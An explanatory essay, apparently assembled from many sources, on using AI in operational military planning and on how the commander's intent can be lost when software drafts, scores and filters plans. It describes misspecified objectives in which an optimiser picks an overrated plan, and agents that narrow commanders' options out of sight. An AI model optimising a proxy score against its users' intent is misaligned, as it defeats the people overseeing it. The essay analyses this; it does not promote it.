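# Using AI for Operational-Level Military Planning, and What Becomes of the Commander's Intent

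## How operational plans are made and what commander's intent is for

Operational-level military planning turns a strategic aim into a campaign by choosing which forces go where, in what order, with what supplies and to what end. Large headquarters follow a set sequence of steps that varies little among Western armed forces. Some now use artificial intelligence for parts of this work. According to *The Impact Of Artificial Intelligence On The Military Decision-Making Process*, AI at the operational level helps to coordinate units, allocate forces and anticipate the enemy's moves through predictive models and wargames.

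Every operational plan carries a commander's intent, a short statement of the operation's purpose and desired end state. When the plan no longer fits the situation, the intent lets subordinates who have lost contact with headquarters or met something unforeseen keep working toward the same end. An AI system that drafts plans or allocates trucks also needs to be given that purpose. This process may preserve the commander's meaning, clarify it, or change it without anyone noticing.

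### Between strategy and tactics

In March 1864 Ulysses S. Grant took command of all the Union armies in the American Civil War. President Lincoln had already set the strategic aim of defeating the Confederacy and restoring the Union. Officers far below Grant decided tactics, such as how a regiment takes a ridge. The Union was weak at the level between strategy and tactics. Its armies had fought largely separate wars, and the Confederates had moved troops between fronts to meet them.

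Grant decided to move all the armies at once that spring. One would go after Robert E. Lee in Virginia, while William T. Sherman would lead about 100,000 men from Chattanooga against Joseph E. Johnston's army in Georgia. Sherman fought a string of battles over four months and took Atlanta in September. No single battle was the purpose of the campaign, and he could lose some of them and still succeed.

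That middle layer is the operational level, where commanders plan campaigns and major operations. The Air Command and Staff College's *Joint Campaigning JC5520 Syllabus* (2026), a course outline from the US Air Force's school for mid-career officers, describes the difficulty using a distinction from the strategist Everett Dolman. The aim of tactics is a favourable culmination, in which one side wins the fight, while the aim of strategy is a favourable continuation, because politics goes on afterwards. Operational planners have to arrange the fights so that their outcomes lead to a political situation worth having.

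In the United States, operational planning falls mainly to the combatant commands, the headquarters responsible for a region or a function, and to the joint forces under them. The U.S. Army War College's *AY27 Campaign Planning Handbook* (2026) addresses planning at these levels. NATO's counterpart, *Allied Joint Doctrine for the Planning of Operations (AJP-5)* (2026), also focuses on the operational level, though commanders above and below it can use the doctrine.

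### From guidance to orders

The American steps come from Joint Publication 5-0, *Joint Planning*, and the Air Command and Staff College teaches the edition of 1 July 2025. NATO issued the current edition of its planning doctrine, Edition B of AJP-5, on 17 June 2026. Neither publication is strictly binding. The Joint Chiefs of Staff's *Joint Doctrine Home* describes joint doctrine as official advice and the commander's judgment as "paramount in all situations", so a commander in a hurry may shorten or merge the steps.

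There are seven of them, plus assessment, which continues for as long as the operation does.

| Step | What it produces | Who owns it |
|---|---|---|
| Planning initiation | First guidance and a timetable | Commander |
| Mission analysis | Tasks, limits, assumptions, risks; a mission statement; a first version of the intent | Staff, except the intent, which is the commander's |
| Course-of-action development | Two or more candidate plans | Staff |
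| Wargaming | Revised candidates, with their weak points and the decisions they will demand | Staff |
| Comparison | A recommendation | Staff |
| Approval | One chosen course of action and a settled intent | Commander |
| Plan or order development | The written plan or order | Staff drafts, commander signs |
| Assessment | A judgment of progress and proposals for change | Staff measures, commander decides |

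Suppose an enemy has cut off the northern province of an allied country by seizing the port of Marren and the coast road that runs north from it. Winter is ten weeks away. A theatre commander orders a joint task force, which has land, sea and air units under one commander, to reopen the port and the road.

Planning begins with guidance. The task force commander reads the order, questions the theatre commander about it and then tells the staff how the problem looks. Speed matters, and the people of the province must not lose their homes because of the operation. The commander wants a first set of options in four days. Guidance can be long. The Marine Corps Association's *Commander’s Intent* notes that it may cover phasing, forms of manoeuvre or the grouping of units, because it is written for planners. The intent must also serve the people who carry out the plan.

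In mission analysis, the staff lists the tasks that the higher order states (reopen the port, secure the road) and those that it only implies, such as clearing mines from the harbour channel. The staff also lists the limits on the force, which include things it must do, such as finishing before the snow, and things it must not do, such as striking the dam above the town. Where facts are missing, planners write down assumptions, for instance that a neighbouring state will allow overflight, and label them so that they get checked. The main product is the mission statement, a sentence that gives who, what, when, where and why. In practice this step overlaps with the one before it. The Air Command and Staff College teaches the two as concurrent, with planners going back over the guidance as the analysis raises questions.

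A course of action is one possible way of accomplishing the mission. For Marren, the staff might develop one course of action that lands troops near the port and another that advances overland from the south. Planners discard any option that the force cannot carry out with what it has, or whose expected losses the objective does not justify. They also discard options that differ only in their details, because the commander needs real alternatives to choose from.

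In wargaming, the staff tests each candidate plan by having one group of officers make the friendly moves and another respond as the enemy would. The groups take turns, and someone records what goes wrong. They might find, for example, that an overland advance stalls on the sixth day at the only bridge that can bear tanks. Such a finding is usually more useful than knowing which side won. The staff can then prepare a branch, a variation of the plan to use if the enemy blows up the bridge, and mark the point at which the commander will have to decide whether to use it.

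The staff compares the remaining candidates against criteria it fixed beforehand, such as speed, risk to the force and harm to civilians. Many staffs weight each criterion and add up the scores, but the commander is free to ignore the total. At the approval step, the commander may accept the staff's recommendation, merge two candidates or send the staff back to do more work.

The staff then writes the order. The standard US Army format has five paragraphs (situation, mission, execution, sustainment, command and signal), usually followed at this level by annexes. The staff sends warning orders before the full order so that subordinate headquarters can start their own planning. Air Command and Staff College students learn all this by working through a fictional crisis in the South China Sea. They write a mission statement on the fifth day of the course and hand in a five-paragraph warning order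 on the ninth.

Assessment covers whether units are doing what the order told them to and whether this is having the desired effect, two questions that are easy to confuse. The tonnes of cargo landed at Marren help answer the first, while the second depends partly on whether families in the province are staying put, which is much harder to count. Later in the same course, the students simulate two days of their own course of action, then tell the commander what developed and what they would change.

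### What the intent is for

The U.S. Army's *Mission Command* (2019) takes its definition of commander's intent from Joint Publication 3-0. An intent states briefly and clearly why the force is carrying out the operation and what military end state the commander wants. Under this definition, intent supports mission command, gives the staff a focus, and helps subordinate and supporting commanders get the result without further orders, "even when the operation does not unfold as planned". The public can read the definition in the Army publication, but the Joint Chiefs of Staff restrict web access to their own current publications to holders of an official access card (*Joint Doctrine Pubs*, 2025).

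The Army's manual is dated 31 July 2019, and an unofficial draft from the USAREUR-AF Operational Data Team (2026), a data office in the Army's command for Europe and Africa, still listed it in March 2026. It leaves the format of the intent to the commander but names three parts that the statement may include. For Marren they might read like this:

> *Purpose:* Keep the people of the northern province in their homes and under their own government through the winter so that the enemy gains nothing by having cut them off.
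>
> *Key tasks:* Reopen Marren to shipping to bring in food and fuel. Keep the coast road open to civilian traffic so that the province can supply itself. Hold one brigade in reserve so that a single setback does not close the road again.
>
> *End state:* The enemy is out of artillery range of the port and the road. Local police have taken over convoy escort from our troops. The provincial government runs the port, and families are staying.

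The purpose here is deliberately broader than the "why" of a mission statement, which would probably stop at restoring access to the province. The U.S. Army wants the purpose to connect the operation with the higher commander's aims, and wants each intent to nest within the intent of the commander two levels up. Key tasks belong to the force as a whole, not to any particular unit. Each comes with its own reason, so that a subordinate who cannot do the task can look for another way to achieve the same aim. The end state describes conditions: where the enemy is, what friendly forces can do, and how civilians are living.

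The Army considers an intent longer than a brief paragraph probably too long, because soldiers two levels down should be able to remember it without the order in front of them. Its manual also expects commanders to prepare the statement personally and, where they can, to deliver it face to face, so that people can ask what a phrase means. The manual quotes Field Marshal William Slim, who led the British Fourteenth Army in Burma. Slim supposed that dozens of operation orders had gone out in his name, but said he drafted only the intention paragraph himself and left the rest to people who could write it better.

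During planning, the intent therefore defines what the candidate plans are meant to achieve. During execution, it also sets the limits within which subordinates may depart from the order. A brigade commander who arrives at the ruined bridge knowing only the task, "secure the coast road", may well wait for engineers, whereas one who knows that the purpose is to get food north might start sending it in fishing boats.

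None of this helps if subordinates understand the words differently from the commander who wrote them. Armies check for this with a back-brief, in which subordinates tell the commander how they understand the mission and plan to carry it out. Grant and Sherman did this by letter. On 4 April 1864 Grant told Sherman to break up Johnston's army and get as far into the enemy's country as he could, doing all possible damage to its means of making war. "I do not propose to lay down for you a plan of campaign," he added, and he asked Sherman to send a plan of his own. Sherman's reply of 10 April repeated the task and added that he would keep Johnston too busy to send any part of his command against Grant or Nathaniel Banks, another Union general. Grant had not spelled that out in the passage that the U.S. Army reproduces, but it was the reason for moving all the armies together, so the reply showed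 that Sherman understood the purpose of his task.

### Mission command

Sherman's freedom to choose his own method is what doctrine now calls mission command, in which the commander states what to achieve and why, and subordinates decide how. The U.S. Army defines mission command as an approach to command and control that lets subordinates make decisions and decentralises execution as far as the situation warrants. *The Impact Of Artificial Intelligence On The Military Decision-Making Process* quotes NATO's definition of it as a philosophy of "centralised, clear intent with decentralised execution".

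The same article argues that the NATO wording can mislead. Readers can take it to mean that headquarters plans and subordinates only execute, but by that definition every army practises mission command, including Russia's, because subordinates always do the executing. On the stricter reading, which the article favours, headquarters sets only the intent, and subordinates plan as well as act. The looser reading is common even among supporters of mission command. Jensen and Kwon (2025), in *The U.S. Army, Artificial Intelligence, and Mission Command*, expect AI to augment mission command, and they describe its orders as "centralized planning, decentralized execution". How much a powerful planning tool at headquarters threatens mission command is disputed, and the answer depends a good deal on which reading is meant.

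The idea began in Prussia. After Napoleon beat Prussia at Jena in 1806, reformers rethinking how to command large armies spread over long distances concluded that officers in the field often understood a battle better than the general staff did. Helmuth von Moltke, chief of that staff from 1857, held that no plan was certain beyond the first encounter with the enemy's main force. *Empowering a Mission Command Climate*, published in the Small Wars Journal, quotes a translation of his advice to commanders "to order no more than is absolutely necessary", with orders becoming shorter and more general the higher their source. The German army wrote this practice, known as *Auftragstaktik*, into its regulations of 1888.

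American officers had similar habits, and the Army's 1905 field regulations already instructed commanders to stress the object and leave the means open. The term "mission command" became prominent much later. Jensen and Kwon trace the revival to the wars in Iraq and Afghanistan, where centralised control could not keep up, and to a 2012 white paper by General Martin Dempsey, then chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff. The doctrine that followed used "mission command" for a philosophy, a set of staff functions and a system. To reduce the confusion, the 2019 manual brought back "command and control" as the general term and kept "mission command" for the approach.

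It also set out seven principles: competence, mutual trust, shared understanding, commander's intent, mission orders, disciplined initiative and risk acceptance. Mission orders stress the result and leave out the method. Disciplined initiative demands more of subordinates, who follow the plan until they see that it no longer suits the situation and then have a duty to depart from it. Before doing so, they weigh the benefit against the risk of disrupting the coordination of the wider operation, consider whether the action serves the higher commander's intent, and contact the commander if there is time.

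The manual's example is the American parachute assault on Sicily in July 1943. Winds of up to 40 knots scattered 3,400 men far from their drop zones, and the plan was unusable within minutes. But the men knew they were there to shield the landing beaches, and small groups of them attacked whatever German or Italian positions they came across, cut telephone lines and blocked roads. The most exaggerated German reports put their number at ten times the true figure.

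Some operations allow less freedom. The U.S. Army expects tighter control when many units must closely coordinate their timing, as in an air assault or a river crossing under fire, and looser control in a pursuit. It also considers factors such as training, trust and legal ambiguity. So a headquarters that issues a detailed, closely timed plan may still be practicing mission command.

Practice already differed from the manual before AI arrived. While the Army was revising the doctrine, General Stephen Townsend said that many soldiers found mission command "confusing or insincere" because what happened in their units differed from what they had read, according to remarks published by Joint Base Langley-Eustis. Some of the commander's intent was already being lost, so software can't be blamed for all of the loss.

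### The art of command, the science of control, and the software

Army doctrine divides a headquarters' work into command and control. The manual describes command as more art than science. It rests on judgment and on "actions only human beings can perform": deciding, delegating, accepting risk and leading. Control means regulating forces so that they accomplish the mission in accordance with the commander's intent. The manual considers this more of a science because it deals with things a staff can measure, such as how fast a column moves, how much fuel it burns and what a weapon does at a given range. The 2019 edition stopped formally defining "art of command" and "science of control" but kept the distinction.

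The line is useful for thinking about AI because it suggests a division of labour in which machines calculate and commanders judge. But it is blurry, as the U.S. Army admits in saying that control takes some art. For example, the same spreadsheet may contain the time a convoy needs to reach the northern province, which is a calculation, and the number of civilian cars to hold at the roadside while it passes, which is a judgment about what the operation is for.

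The AI used in this work usually sits inside a decision-support system, which gathers data and proposes or compares options while a person keeps the formal decision. A language model learns to predict what comes next from large amounts of text. This training lets it summarise an order from higher headquarters, answer questions about it or draft a course of action. It processes the commander's purpose as text, like the rest of its input. An AI agent, often built around a language model, pursues a goal over many steps, using tools and choosing its own next actions. It might look up the roads around Marren, run a movement simulation, find a weak bridge and start again with another route.

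The optimiser is an older and narrower kind of program. It searches the possible plans for the one with the highest score, and people have to write down beforehand what earns a score. For the Marren convoys they might choose

*score = tonnes delivered − 50 × trucks lost*

and let the program search the schedules that the roads, drivers and fuel allow. The 50 looks like a technical setting, but it is a decision that one truck is worth fifty tonnes of supplies. Families do not appear in the formula at all. Two schedules that deliver the same tonnage and lose the same number of trucks get the same score, even if one of them empties the province (such a gap between what the commander wants and what the system acts on is called value misspecification).

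Can a plan be valid and approved and still not be what the commander meant? Suppose the best schedule reserves the coast road for military convoys during the day and leaves it to civilians at night. The road is open to civilian traffic, as the key task requires. The port works, the tonnage is the highest of any option, the force finishes before the snow, and the wargame found no problem more serious than one with a bridge. A human staff could have written the same schedule. The commander reads the summary and signs. Within a month, people who will not drive a mined road in the dark have begun to leave the province for good.

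## The AI planning systems now in use and what they are allowed to do

Three American programmes account for most of what the public knows about AI in large headquarters. Thunderforge began as a tool for planning campaigns. Maven Smart System was originally for finding targets but has since spread into other staff work. Agent Network, the newest, is meant to cover work from campaign planning to strikes, although the Pentagon has so far talked mostly about strikes. In all three, a person formally makes the decision, but officials have published much less about what that person has to examine first.

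### Thunderforge

In March 2025 the Defense Innovation Unit, the Pentagon office that buys technology from commercial companies, hired Scale AI to build a prototype planning system for two combatant commands. According to DefenseScoop's *Combatant commands to get new generative AI tech for operational planning, wargaming*, Scale AI supplies the AI agents, Anduril its Lattice software and Microsoft a large language model. Breaking Defense's *AI for war plans* describes Lattice as a data-sharing system. Planners need one because data on bridge weight limits, port stocks and unit readiness often sit in separate, ageing databases. Staff officers can spend hundreds of hours gathering this data before they start to compare options.

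The unit wanted software that could do much of the staff's planning work. The software had to summarise large volumes of information, draft plans and orders, wargame courses of action and compare their advantages and risks. Only the commander's guidance, intent and final choice fall clearly outside that list. According to the contract announcement quoted by MeriTalk, the agents would "simulate wargaming and planning scenarios and refine proposed courses of action". Agents that can wargame a plan and revise it could repeat the cycle many times before anyone reads the result.

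Thunderforge's first two users were European Command and Indo-Pacific Command. The Pentagon restored the latter's old name, U.S. Pacific Command, in June 2026 (U.S. Pacific Command, 2026). DefenseScoop reported that the commands would use Thunderforge for campaign development, theatre-wide resource allocation and strategic assessment, which makes it an operational-level tool. Scale AI promised that it would be "always under human oversight", and the unit's solicitation asked for faster planning "while maintaining rigor and human judgment". In practice, that seems to mean that staff officers review drafts, but neither phrase specifies whether they must check a draft's assumptions or only its conclusions.

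Indo-Pacific Command planned to try Thunderforge in Pacific Sentry, an annual exercise in which the headquarters staff and the commands under it fight a simulated enemy. The staff had already used online AI tools in the first half of the exercise, in April 2025. Bob Stephenson, the command's director of requirements and resources, described the plan for the second half in Defense One's *INDOPACOM brings AI to wargaming exercise*. He wanted to combine reasoning models, which work through a problem in steps before answering, with Thunderforge's simulations and its assessment of courses of action. The exercise helps to certify the subordinate commands as ready for combat, so misleading output from the tools could have put their certification at risk. Stephenson spoke the week before the second half began, so the interview is evidence only of what the command intended, not of how the plans turned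 out.

Later evidence comes largely from Scale AI, the seller. *Media Monitor* (2026), a news item promoting a Scale AI e-book, reported that both commands had Thunderforge by October 2026 and repeated a claim that planning teams finished mission analysis 36% faster. Bloomberg Government's *Meta-Backed Scale AI Wins $500 Million Defense Department Deal* (2026) reported that the company's contract for sifting data and assisting decisions had grown fivefold since the previous September. This spending is a better sign of demand for Scale AI's tools than the promotional item, but it doesn't show whether the plans are any good.

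Scale AI's own ambitions go further. *Agentic Warfare*, by the company's executives, says that agentic systems "deliver every option" before the enemy has acted. No commander can read every option, so someone, or some rule in the software, has to discard most of them. A staff that discards an option because too many people would die is judging what the operation is worth.

### Maven Smart System

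Project Maven started in 2017 to relieve intelligence analysts who spent sixteen-hour days watching drone video, as the Pentagon's AI chief, Cameron Stanley (2026), told a House subcommittee in his *Written Statement for the Record*. According to Lawfare, the platform that displays the results dates to 2018, when the project began working with several organisations on prototypes. Palantir's prototype largely won out and became Maven Smart System.

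The US Army's XVIII Airborne Corps turned the prototype into a working tool through its Scarlet Dragon exercises. The first took place in late 2020, and Army Times' *This system may allow small Army teams to probe 1,000 targets* counted at least ten rounds of development after it. CSET's *Building the Tech Coalition*, a case study from a Georgetown University technology-policy centre, found that the corps matched the most efficient artillery firing in recent history with nearly 2,000 fewer soldiers. This work was tactical. The soldiers found targets and assigned guns to them, while others decided the purpose of the campaign.

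Maven then spread quickly. In September 2025 the Marine Corps bought a licence covering every Marine (U.S. Marine Corps, *Marine Corps partners with Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office*, 2025). By March 2026 every combatant command used the system (Bloomberg Government, *Pentagon to Push AI Battlefield Integration With Focus on Maven*, 2026). Deputy Defense Secretary Steve Feinberg had by then ordered the Pentagon to make it a programme of record, which would give it stable funding. A senior official quoted in Harper's *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System* (2026) put the number of users at about 50,000 in January and more than 100,000 in September, after the war with Iran had driven up demand.

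Estimates of Maven's user count vary, and not every account holder uses it regularly. CSIS's *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?* estimates roughly 80,000 users, based on a reported 20,000 in May 2025 and Palantir's claim that the number doubles every six months. A year after the May 2025 figure, Stanley told Congress there were "over 50 thousand". Hvylya's *130 Sites, 1 Billion Detections* cites a rear admiral's figures for Central Command, which runs US operations in the Middle East. It has 13,000 accounts, but only 2,500 people log in at least a few times a week.

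Little of the documented use is operational planning. Harper reports that in September 2026 Stanley called the military "really good" at the tactical uses but not good at connecting its logistics and supply chains to prepare for a fight of 90 or 180 days. CSET's *Beyond Targeting*, published earlier that year, likewise treats two operational-level jobs as possible uses of systems like Maven, not current ones. These are resupplying artillery units with ammunition and running the 72-hour cycle that produces each day's plan for air sorties. The main obstacle in both was data, much of which existed only in individual units' slides and spreadsheets.

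The gap may be closing. Maven now takes in data on logistics, readiness and budgets, according to Defense One's *Maven is becoming the Pentagon’s everything app* (2026). *Tech expert ‘embeds’ prototyped dozens of apps alongside Transcom operators* (Vincent, 2026) reports on AI tools at Transportation Command, which moves US forces around the world. European Command has turned Maven into what Stanley calls its Decision Advantage Environment, a command-and-control system that replaces the older shared picture of where forces are. European Command's next project with the Pentagon's AI office is to add agents that help with decisions.

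Assurances about human control have not kept up with this widening. Admiral Brad Cooper, whom CSET quotes, promised that people would always make the final decision on which targets US forces shoot at, and when. His promise covers strikes, but not what the shared map leaves out. A planner at Marren could open the map and find enemy guns, fuel stocks and convoy positions, but nothing about how many families are trying to use the coast road. The plan could then overlook those families, even though Maven had not proposed or approved anything.

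It is also unclear who is responsible for the system. *Questions about DOD's frontier AI organization linger after Trump-ordered rebrand* (Vincent, 2026) reports that Pentagon spokespersons declined in November 2026 to confirm who was running the Maven programme. The office in charge, formerly the Chief Digital and AI Office and now the Super Intelligence Office, had removed all but two of its leadership posts from its website.

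### Agent Network and the January 2026 strategy

The Department of War (2026), as the administration now calls the Defense Department, created Agent Network as one of seven "pace-setting" projects in its *Artificial Intelligence Strategy for the Department of War*. Secretary Pete Hegseth sent the strategy to commanders as a memo on 9 January. The project was to develop agents for managing battles and supporting decisions "from campaign planning to kill chain execution". The kill chain is the series of steps from finding a target to striking it.

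The launch in June 2026 was narrower. In the Department of War's *DOW Unleashes 'Agent Network' to Transform AI-Enabled Battle Management and Targeting*, officials named Pacific, Southern and European Commands as partners, with Palantir and a smaller firm, Lumbra, as contractors. The agents continuously scan intelligence and operational systems and present commanders with options "within seconds". Perez, reporting for MeriTalk, adds that they will recommend courses of action and will first be used for decision-making and "predictive targeting". So the agents' role includes campaign planning, but the launch announcement was mostly about targeting.

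The limits on Agent Network also concern targeting. The Department of War states that the system "does not autonomously select or strike targets" and leaves commanders in charge of every decision. But an agent that scans thousands of reports and presents three options has already filtered out a great deal of information. The commander can reject all three options but may never see a report that would have justified a different one.

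Overseeing AI agents could prove harder than the launch announcement implies. In Washington Technology's *Agentic-AI tools aims to give US commanders new target options ‘within seconds’* (2026), an intelligence security official from outside the programme described the enthusiasm for agents but conceded that tracking how each one performs is a major challenge. The article paraphrases the official as saying that governing all of them "will be nearly impossible". Stanley testified that more than 60,000 agents were already running on GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's general-purpose AI platform. Four months later, another official complained in Vincent's *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (2026) of being unable to build agents on GenAI.mil at all. Access may vary, or the official may have meant agents more capable than most of the 60,000.

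A third official had told staff to run every product through AI at least once before bringing it in. Orders like that could lead a planning staff to use a language model outside the named programmes.

Hegseth also wrote in his memo that the Pentagon should treat moving too slowly as a bigger risk than "imperfect alignment". In AI research, alignment means that a system pursues the aims its users intend, and *Off Target* (2026), a working paper from the Washington think tank CNAS, reads the sentence in that sense. On this reading, Hegseth was accepting that AI systems may sometimes fail to pursue their users' aims, which is the failure that matters most for a commander's intent.

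Hegseth may instead have meant that offices shouldn't wait until they all agree. The sentence appears under the heading "Speed Wins", in a paragraph about how fast the department learns and adopts AI, and the order that follows it is for monthly figures on deployment speed. Hegseth never defines alignment, and elsewhere in the memo he uses "aligned" and "aligns" only for policies that agree with one another.

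Hegseth's memo rewards speed. It lists testing and certification among the areas where officials should remove "blockers", and it sets up a board that can waive requirements not set by law. Exercises that make no meaningful use of AI face a budget review. Hegseth also ordered officials to measure both usage and "mission impact", and he made future funding depend mainly on the two together. But a programme office can count its users every week, while the effect on a campaign may take months to show and be hard to trace to the software.

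CNAS doesn't object to the urgency, but it argues that alignment will matter more as systems become more capable. It notes that systems supporting operational planning currently lack the authority to execute decisions. It expects there will be pressure to relax that limit, because a good planning system becomes more useful once it connects to the systems that command forces.

### NATO, Britain and China

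NATO has the best-documented programme outside the United States, and it runs on the same software. The alliance bought its version of Maven in March 2025 for Allied Command Operations, which plans and conducts all its operations, according to the Wikipedia article *Project Maven*. The system reached full operational capability on 22 June 2026. *Maven Smart System achieves full operating capability with NATO* (Rozouvan, 2026) reports that it met all the command's requirements and was cleared for classified networks. The American colonel in charge said NATO could now use it for "everything, including exercises, missions and activities". This shows that the system is approved and technically ready for use, but not that NATO planners have drafted a campaign with it.

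According to the same Wikipedia article, the British government announced a partnership with Palantir in September 2025 to develop AI for decision-making and targeting, with opportunities worth up to £750 million over five years. The announcement describes what the two sides hope to build, and Britain has so far shown less than this.

China's aims are visible mainly through its military purchasing. CSET examined thousands of requests for proposals that the People's Liberation Army (PLA) published in 2023 and 2024 to identify its priorities for AI in command, intelligence and targeting. A request shows what some part of the PLA wanted to buy, not what a theatre headquarters uses. Defense One's article on Pacific Sentry cites slightly stronger evidence, a report by Strider Technologies and the Special Competitive Studies Project, which found that some firms developing AI for decision support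 and combat simulation had already won PLA contracts. None of this shows that a Chinese headquarters has planned a campaign with AI, though secrecy would hide any such use.

### When the model changes

A headquarters can change the language model inside platforms such as Thunderforge, Maven and Agent Network while the screens stay much the same. Indo-Pacific Command had to prepare for such a change at short notice in 2026.

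The command was using AI throughout its headquarters by early 2025, and one Pentagon official called it "probably one of the premier users" of Claude, Anthropic's model. It had little choice of supplier. Defense One's *It would take the Pentagon months to replace Anthropic’s AI tools* (2026) reports that the Pentagon offered only two large generative models on its classified networks, and only Claude was a frontier model. One reason was that Claude was the easiest to install on Amazon's cloud, which supplies the largest part of the Pentagon's cloud computing.

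Anthropic would not allow the military to use Claude for mass surveillance of US citizens or for fully autonomous weapons. The Pentagon insisted on being able to use it for "all lawful purposes", in keeping with Hegseth's January order that every AI contract permit any lawful use. Indo-Pacific Command held a summit on putting AI into joint operations on 23 and 24 February 2026, where one of its experimenters called AI integration "a present reality" (U.S. Indo-Pacific Command, *USINDOPACOM AI Summit Focuses on Practical Integration*, 2026). Within days, President Trump told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's tools.

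Less than two weeks later, Stephenson asked a conference in Honolulu "what happens when you concentrate on one [AI] model" and it suddenly isn't available (Defense One, *INDOPACOM was all in on Anthropic. Now it's working to adjust*, 2026). He had begun planning in September 2025 to make the command "model-neutral", able to switch between suppliers, and was now "just going faster". He wanted AI agents to do work close to operational planning, handling questions that affect one another, such as whether a ship has the fuel to reach its firing position and where it will reload afterwards.

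Bloomberg Government's *Pentagon Moving to Replace Anthropic Amid AI Feud, Official Says* (2026) reports that in March Stanley expected to need more than a month just to begin the switch across the military. By September, according to Vincent's report on the migration, Under Secretary Emil Michael put it at about 90% complete, with Maven's share finished months earlier. Meanwhile, a federal judge had ruled the Pentagon's designation of Anthropic as a supply-chain risk unlawful, according to news reports quoted in CDR Salamander's *Understand Anthropic vs. Department of War* (2026). Michael said that a second designation still stood, and the migration continued. He also said it had been a mistake to rely on one model, whoever made it.

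Michael told reporters that Maven's users liked the newer versions of ChatGPT better than Claude and found xAI's Grok much faster than either. He said the models "each have different attributes depending on the mission". These differences are a good reason to keep several models, but they also mean that switching models can change the plan.

Suppose the Marren staff give the same order to two models and ask for the three greatest risks to the operation. The models learned from different text, and their developers trained them to prefer somewhat different answers. Both will probably follow the order where it is explicit, but their answers on anything it leaves out will depend on their training. One might list the loss of civilian traffic on the coast road, while the other lists a third threat to the convoys. Planners build their courses of action around the listed risks, so the commander receives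 different options depending on the model, even though nobody has altered the commander's intent.

Staff habits add to the problem, because officers learn over months of use which of a model's answers need a second look. Lauren Kahn studies automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output over one's own judgment or contrary evidence. She told Scientific American that she worried the risk of it would be slightly higher early in the changeover, because people would be checking for Claude's mistakes while its replacement made new ones. The sources who spoke to Defense One in February also expected that operators would have to reconfigure their input data and validate the new models again. None of them described an actual plan that came out differently, so the evidence is indirect.

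This applies well beyond one dispute. Hegseth's strategy calls for the force to get the latest models within 30 days of their public release, so staffs could face a smaller version of the same change several times a year. Having several models could also help them. If one model's summary of the Marren order includes a paragraph on the civilians and another's omits them, the staff has a reason to ask the commander how much the civilians matter.

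## Stating the commander's intent so that a machine can act on it

Suppose the Marren staff do ask, and the commander answers that civilian traffic on the coast road matters more than the speed of the military build-up. A human planner can work from that sentence, but someone has to choose how to represent it for software, and every representation loses some of the meaning.

### Five ways to enter the intent

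| Form | At Marren | What it keeps | What it loses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Free text in a prompt | The whole intent statement | Reasons, emphasis, exceptions | A single fixed meaning |
| Structured fields | Task: secure road. Purpose: civilian supply. Deadline: first snow | Items that software can check and pass on exactly | Anything that has no field |
| Hard limits | Never close the road for more than two hours | A guarantee, if the software can measure the limit | Any reason to stay well clear of the limit, or to break it |
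| Numerical weights | Civilian access counts twice as much as speed | An explicit trade-off that others can inspect | The reasons behind the numbers |
| Preferences learned from past decisions | The commander's choices in earlier exercises | Judgments the commander cannot put into words | Whatever is new about this operation |

A headquarters will probably mix these forms. A language model might read the free text and fill in the fields or weights that an optimiser needs, which can change the meaning. In *OrbitTAMP* (2026), a planning system for spacecraft, the language model fills in only what the operator's command explicitly supports and leaves the other fields blank. Later stages of planning preserve every entry, so a wrong guess at the start would survive to the end. At Marren, somebody who saw a blank field for the road's opening hours would ask about it, but a guess of "night only"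 would look like part of the order.

The spacecraft researchers' testing method also shows why military intent is harder. To know exactly what each operator meant, they generated the commands from complete mission specifications. A commander starts with a purpose, and there is no complete specification to check the software against.

Hard limits suit some parts of an intent better than others. *Meaningful human command* (2023) proposes "advance control directives", in which people authorise beforehand what an autonomous system may do while nobody can reach it. An order not to strike the dam fits this form well, but "Keep the people in their homes" doesn't, because whether a plan achieves it depends on what thousands of families decide.

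Setting weights requires deciding what to count. *Information-Theoretic Aggregation of Ethical Attributes in Simulated-Command* (2025) suggests dividing harm to non-combatants into physical, functional, economic, psychological and social harm. A family that leaves Marren for good suffers at least three of these, and somebody has to decide how much each one counts against a day's delay.

### When the highest score picks the wrong plan

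Two letters make value misspecification easier to discuss. Let *U(p)* be how highly the commander would rate plan *p* after understanding all its consequences, and let *V(p)* be the score that the system gives it. The system picks the plan with the highest *V*. The commander's loss is then

*L = (highest U of any plan considered) − (U of the plan with the highest V)*

If the commander's favourite plan scores highest under *V*, the loss is zero, however badly *V* ranks the others. Nobody can write *U* down in full, and commanders may discover part of it only when they see a plan they dislike.

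Now let the staff write two plans for Marren and let software find two more.

| Plan | U | V |
|---|---|---|
| A (staff) | 60 | 62 |
| B (staff) | 50 | 55 |
| C (software) | 75 | 78 |
| D (software) | 20 | 95 |

With only the staff's plans to choose from, the system picks A and the loss is zero. With all four it picks D, perhaps a schedule that gives the road to military convoys all day, and the loss is 55. The search found a better plan than the staff had, but it also found D, which scored highest because of a fault in the score.

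A plan can score highly because it is good or because the score overrates it. Searching more plans turns up more of both kinds, and picking the highest-scoring plan favours those that are overrated. A larger search can still give the commander a much better plan, even though that plan falls further short of the best one available. Suppose the score *V* is the plan's true value *U* plus a random error, and that *U* and the error are independent and follow bell curves of equal width. With ten plans to choose from, the chosen plan is on average 1.09 standard deviations better than a typical one and 0.45 short of the best. With a thousand plans, it is 2.29 better than a typical one and 0.95 short of the best.

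The result is worse when a few errors are enormous, or when the score rises because something the commander values is falling. For example, each extra hour that convoys spend on the road raises their deliveries and takes an hour away from families. *Take Goodhart Seriously* (Maier, Maier and David, 2025) argues that under strong optimisation the true value may fall as the score rises, and that nobody can locate the turning point beforehand. Goodhart's law is the tendency of a measure to stop being a good guide once people or machines optimise for it. The paper is mainly about highly capable general-purpose AI, and a tool that compares a few hundred convoy schedules may never reach the turning point. But the staff could not tell from *V* alone whether it had, because *V* rises in either case.

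The US Army in Vietnam had the same problem without AI. General William Westmoreland's strategy was attrition, which meant killing soldiers faster than the enemy could replace them, and the body count became a leading measure of progress. The larger purpose was a South Vietnamese state that could survive, but an operation could produce a high body count while turning a district against that state.

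Officers' careers came to depend partly on the body count, so thousands of people looked for ways to raise it. In Operation Speedy Express, in the Mekong Delta from December 1968 to May 1969, the 9th Infantry Division reported nearly 11,000 enemy dead but captured only 748 weapons. An Army inspector general's report later concluded that there might have been 5,000 to 7,000 civilian casualties. Commanders can run a war by a measure they know is bad. When Douglas Kinnard, a retired general, surveyed Army generals who had commanded in Vietnam, only 2% called the body count a valid way to measure progress.

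### Where the errors come from

For the key task "keep the coast road open to civilian traffic", the staff might forget to say that families need the road in daylight. One more sentence would fix that omission.

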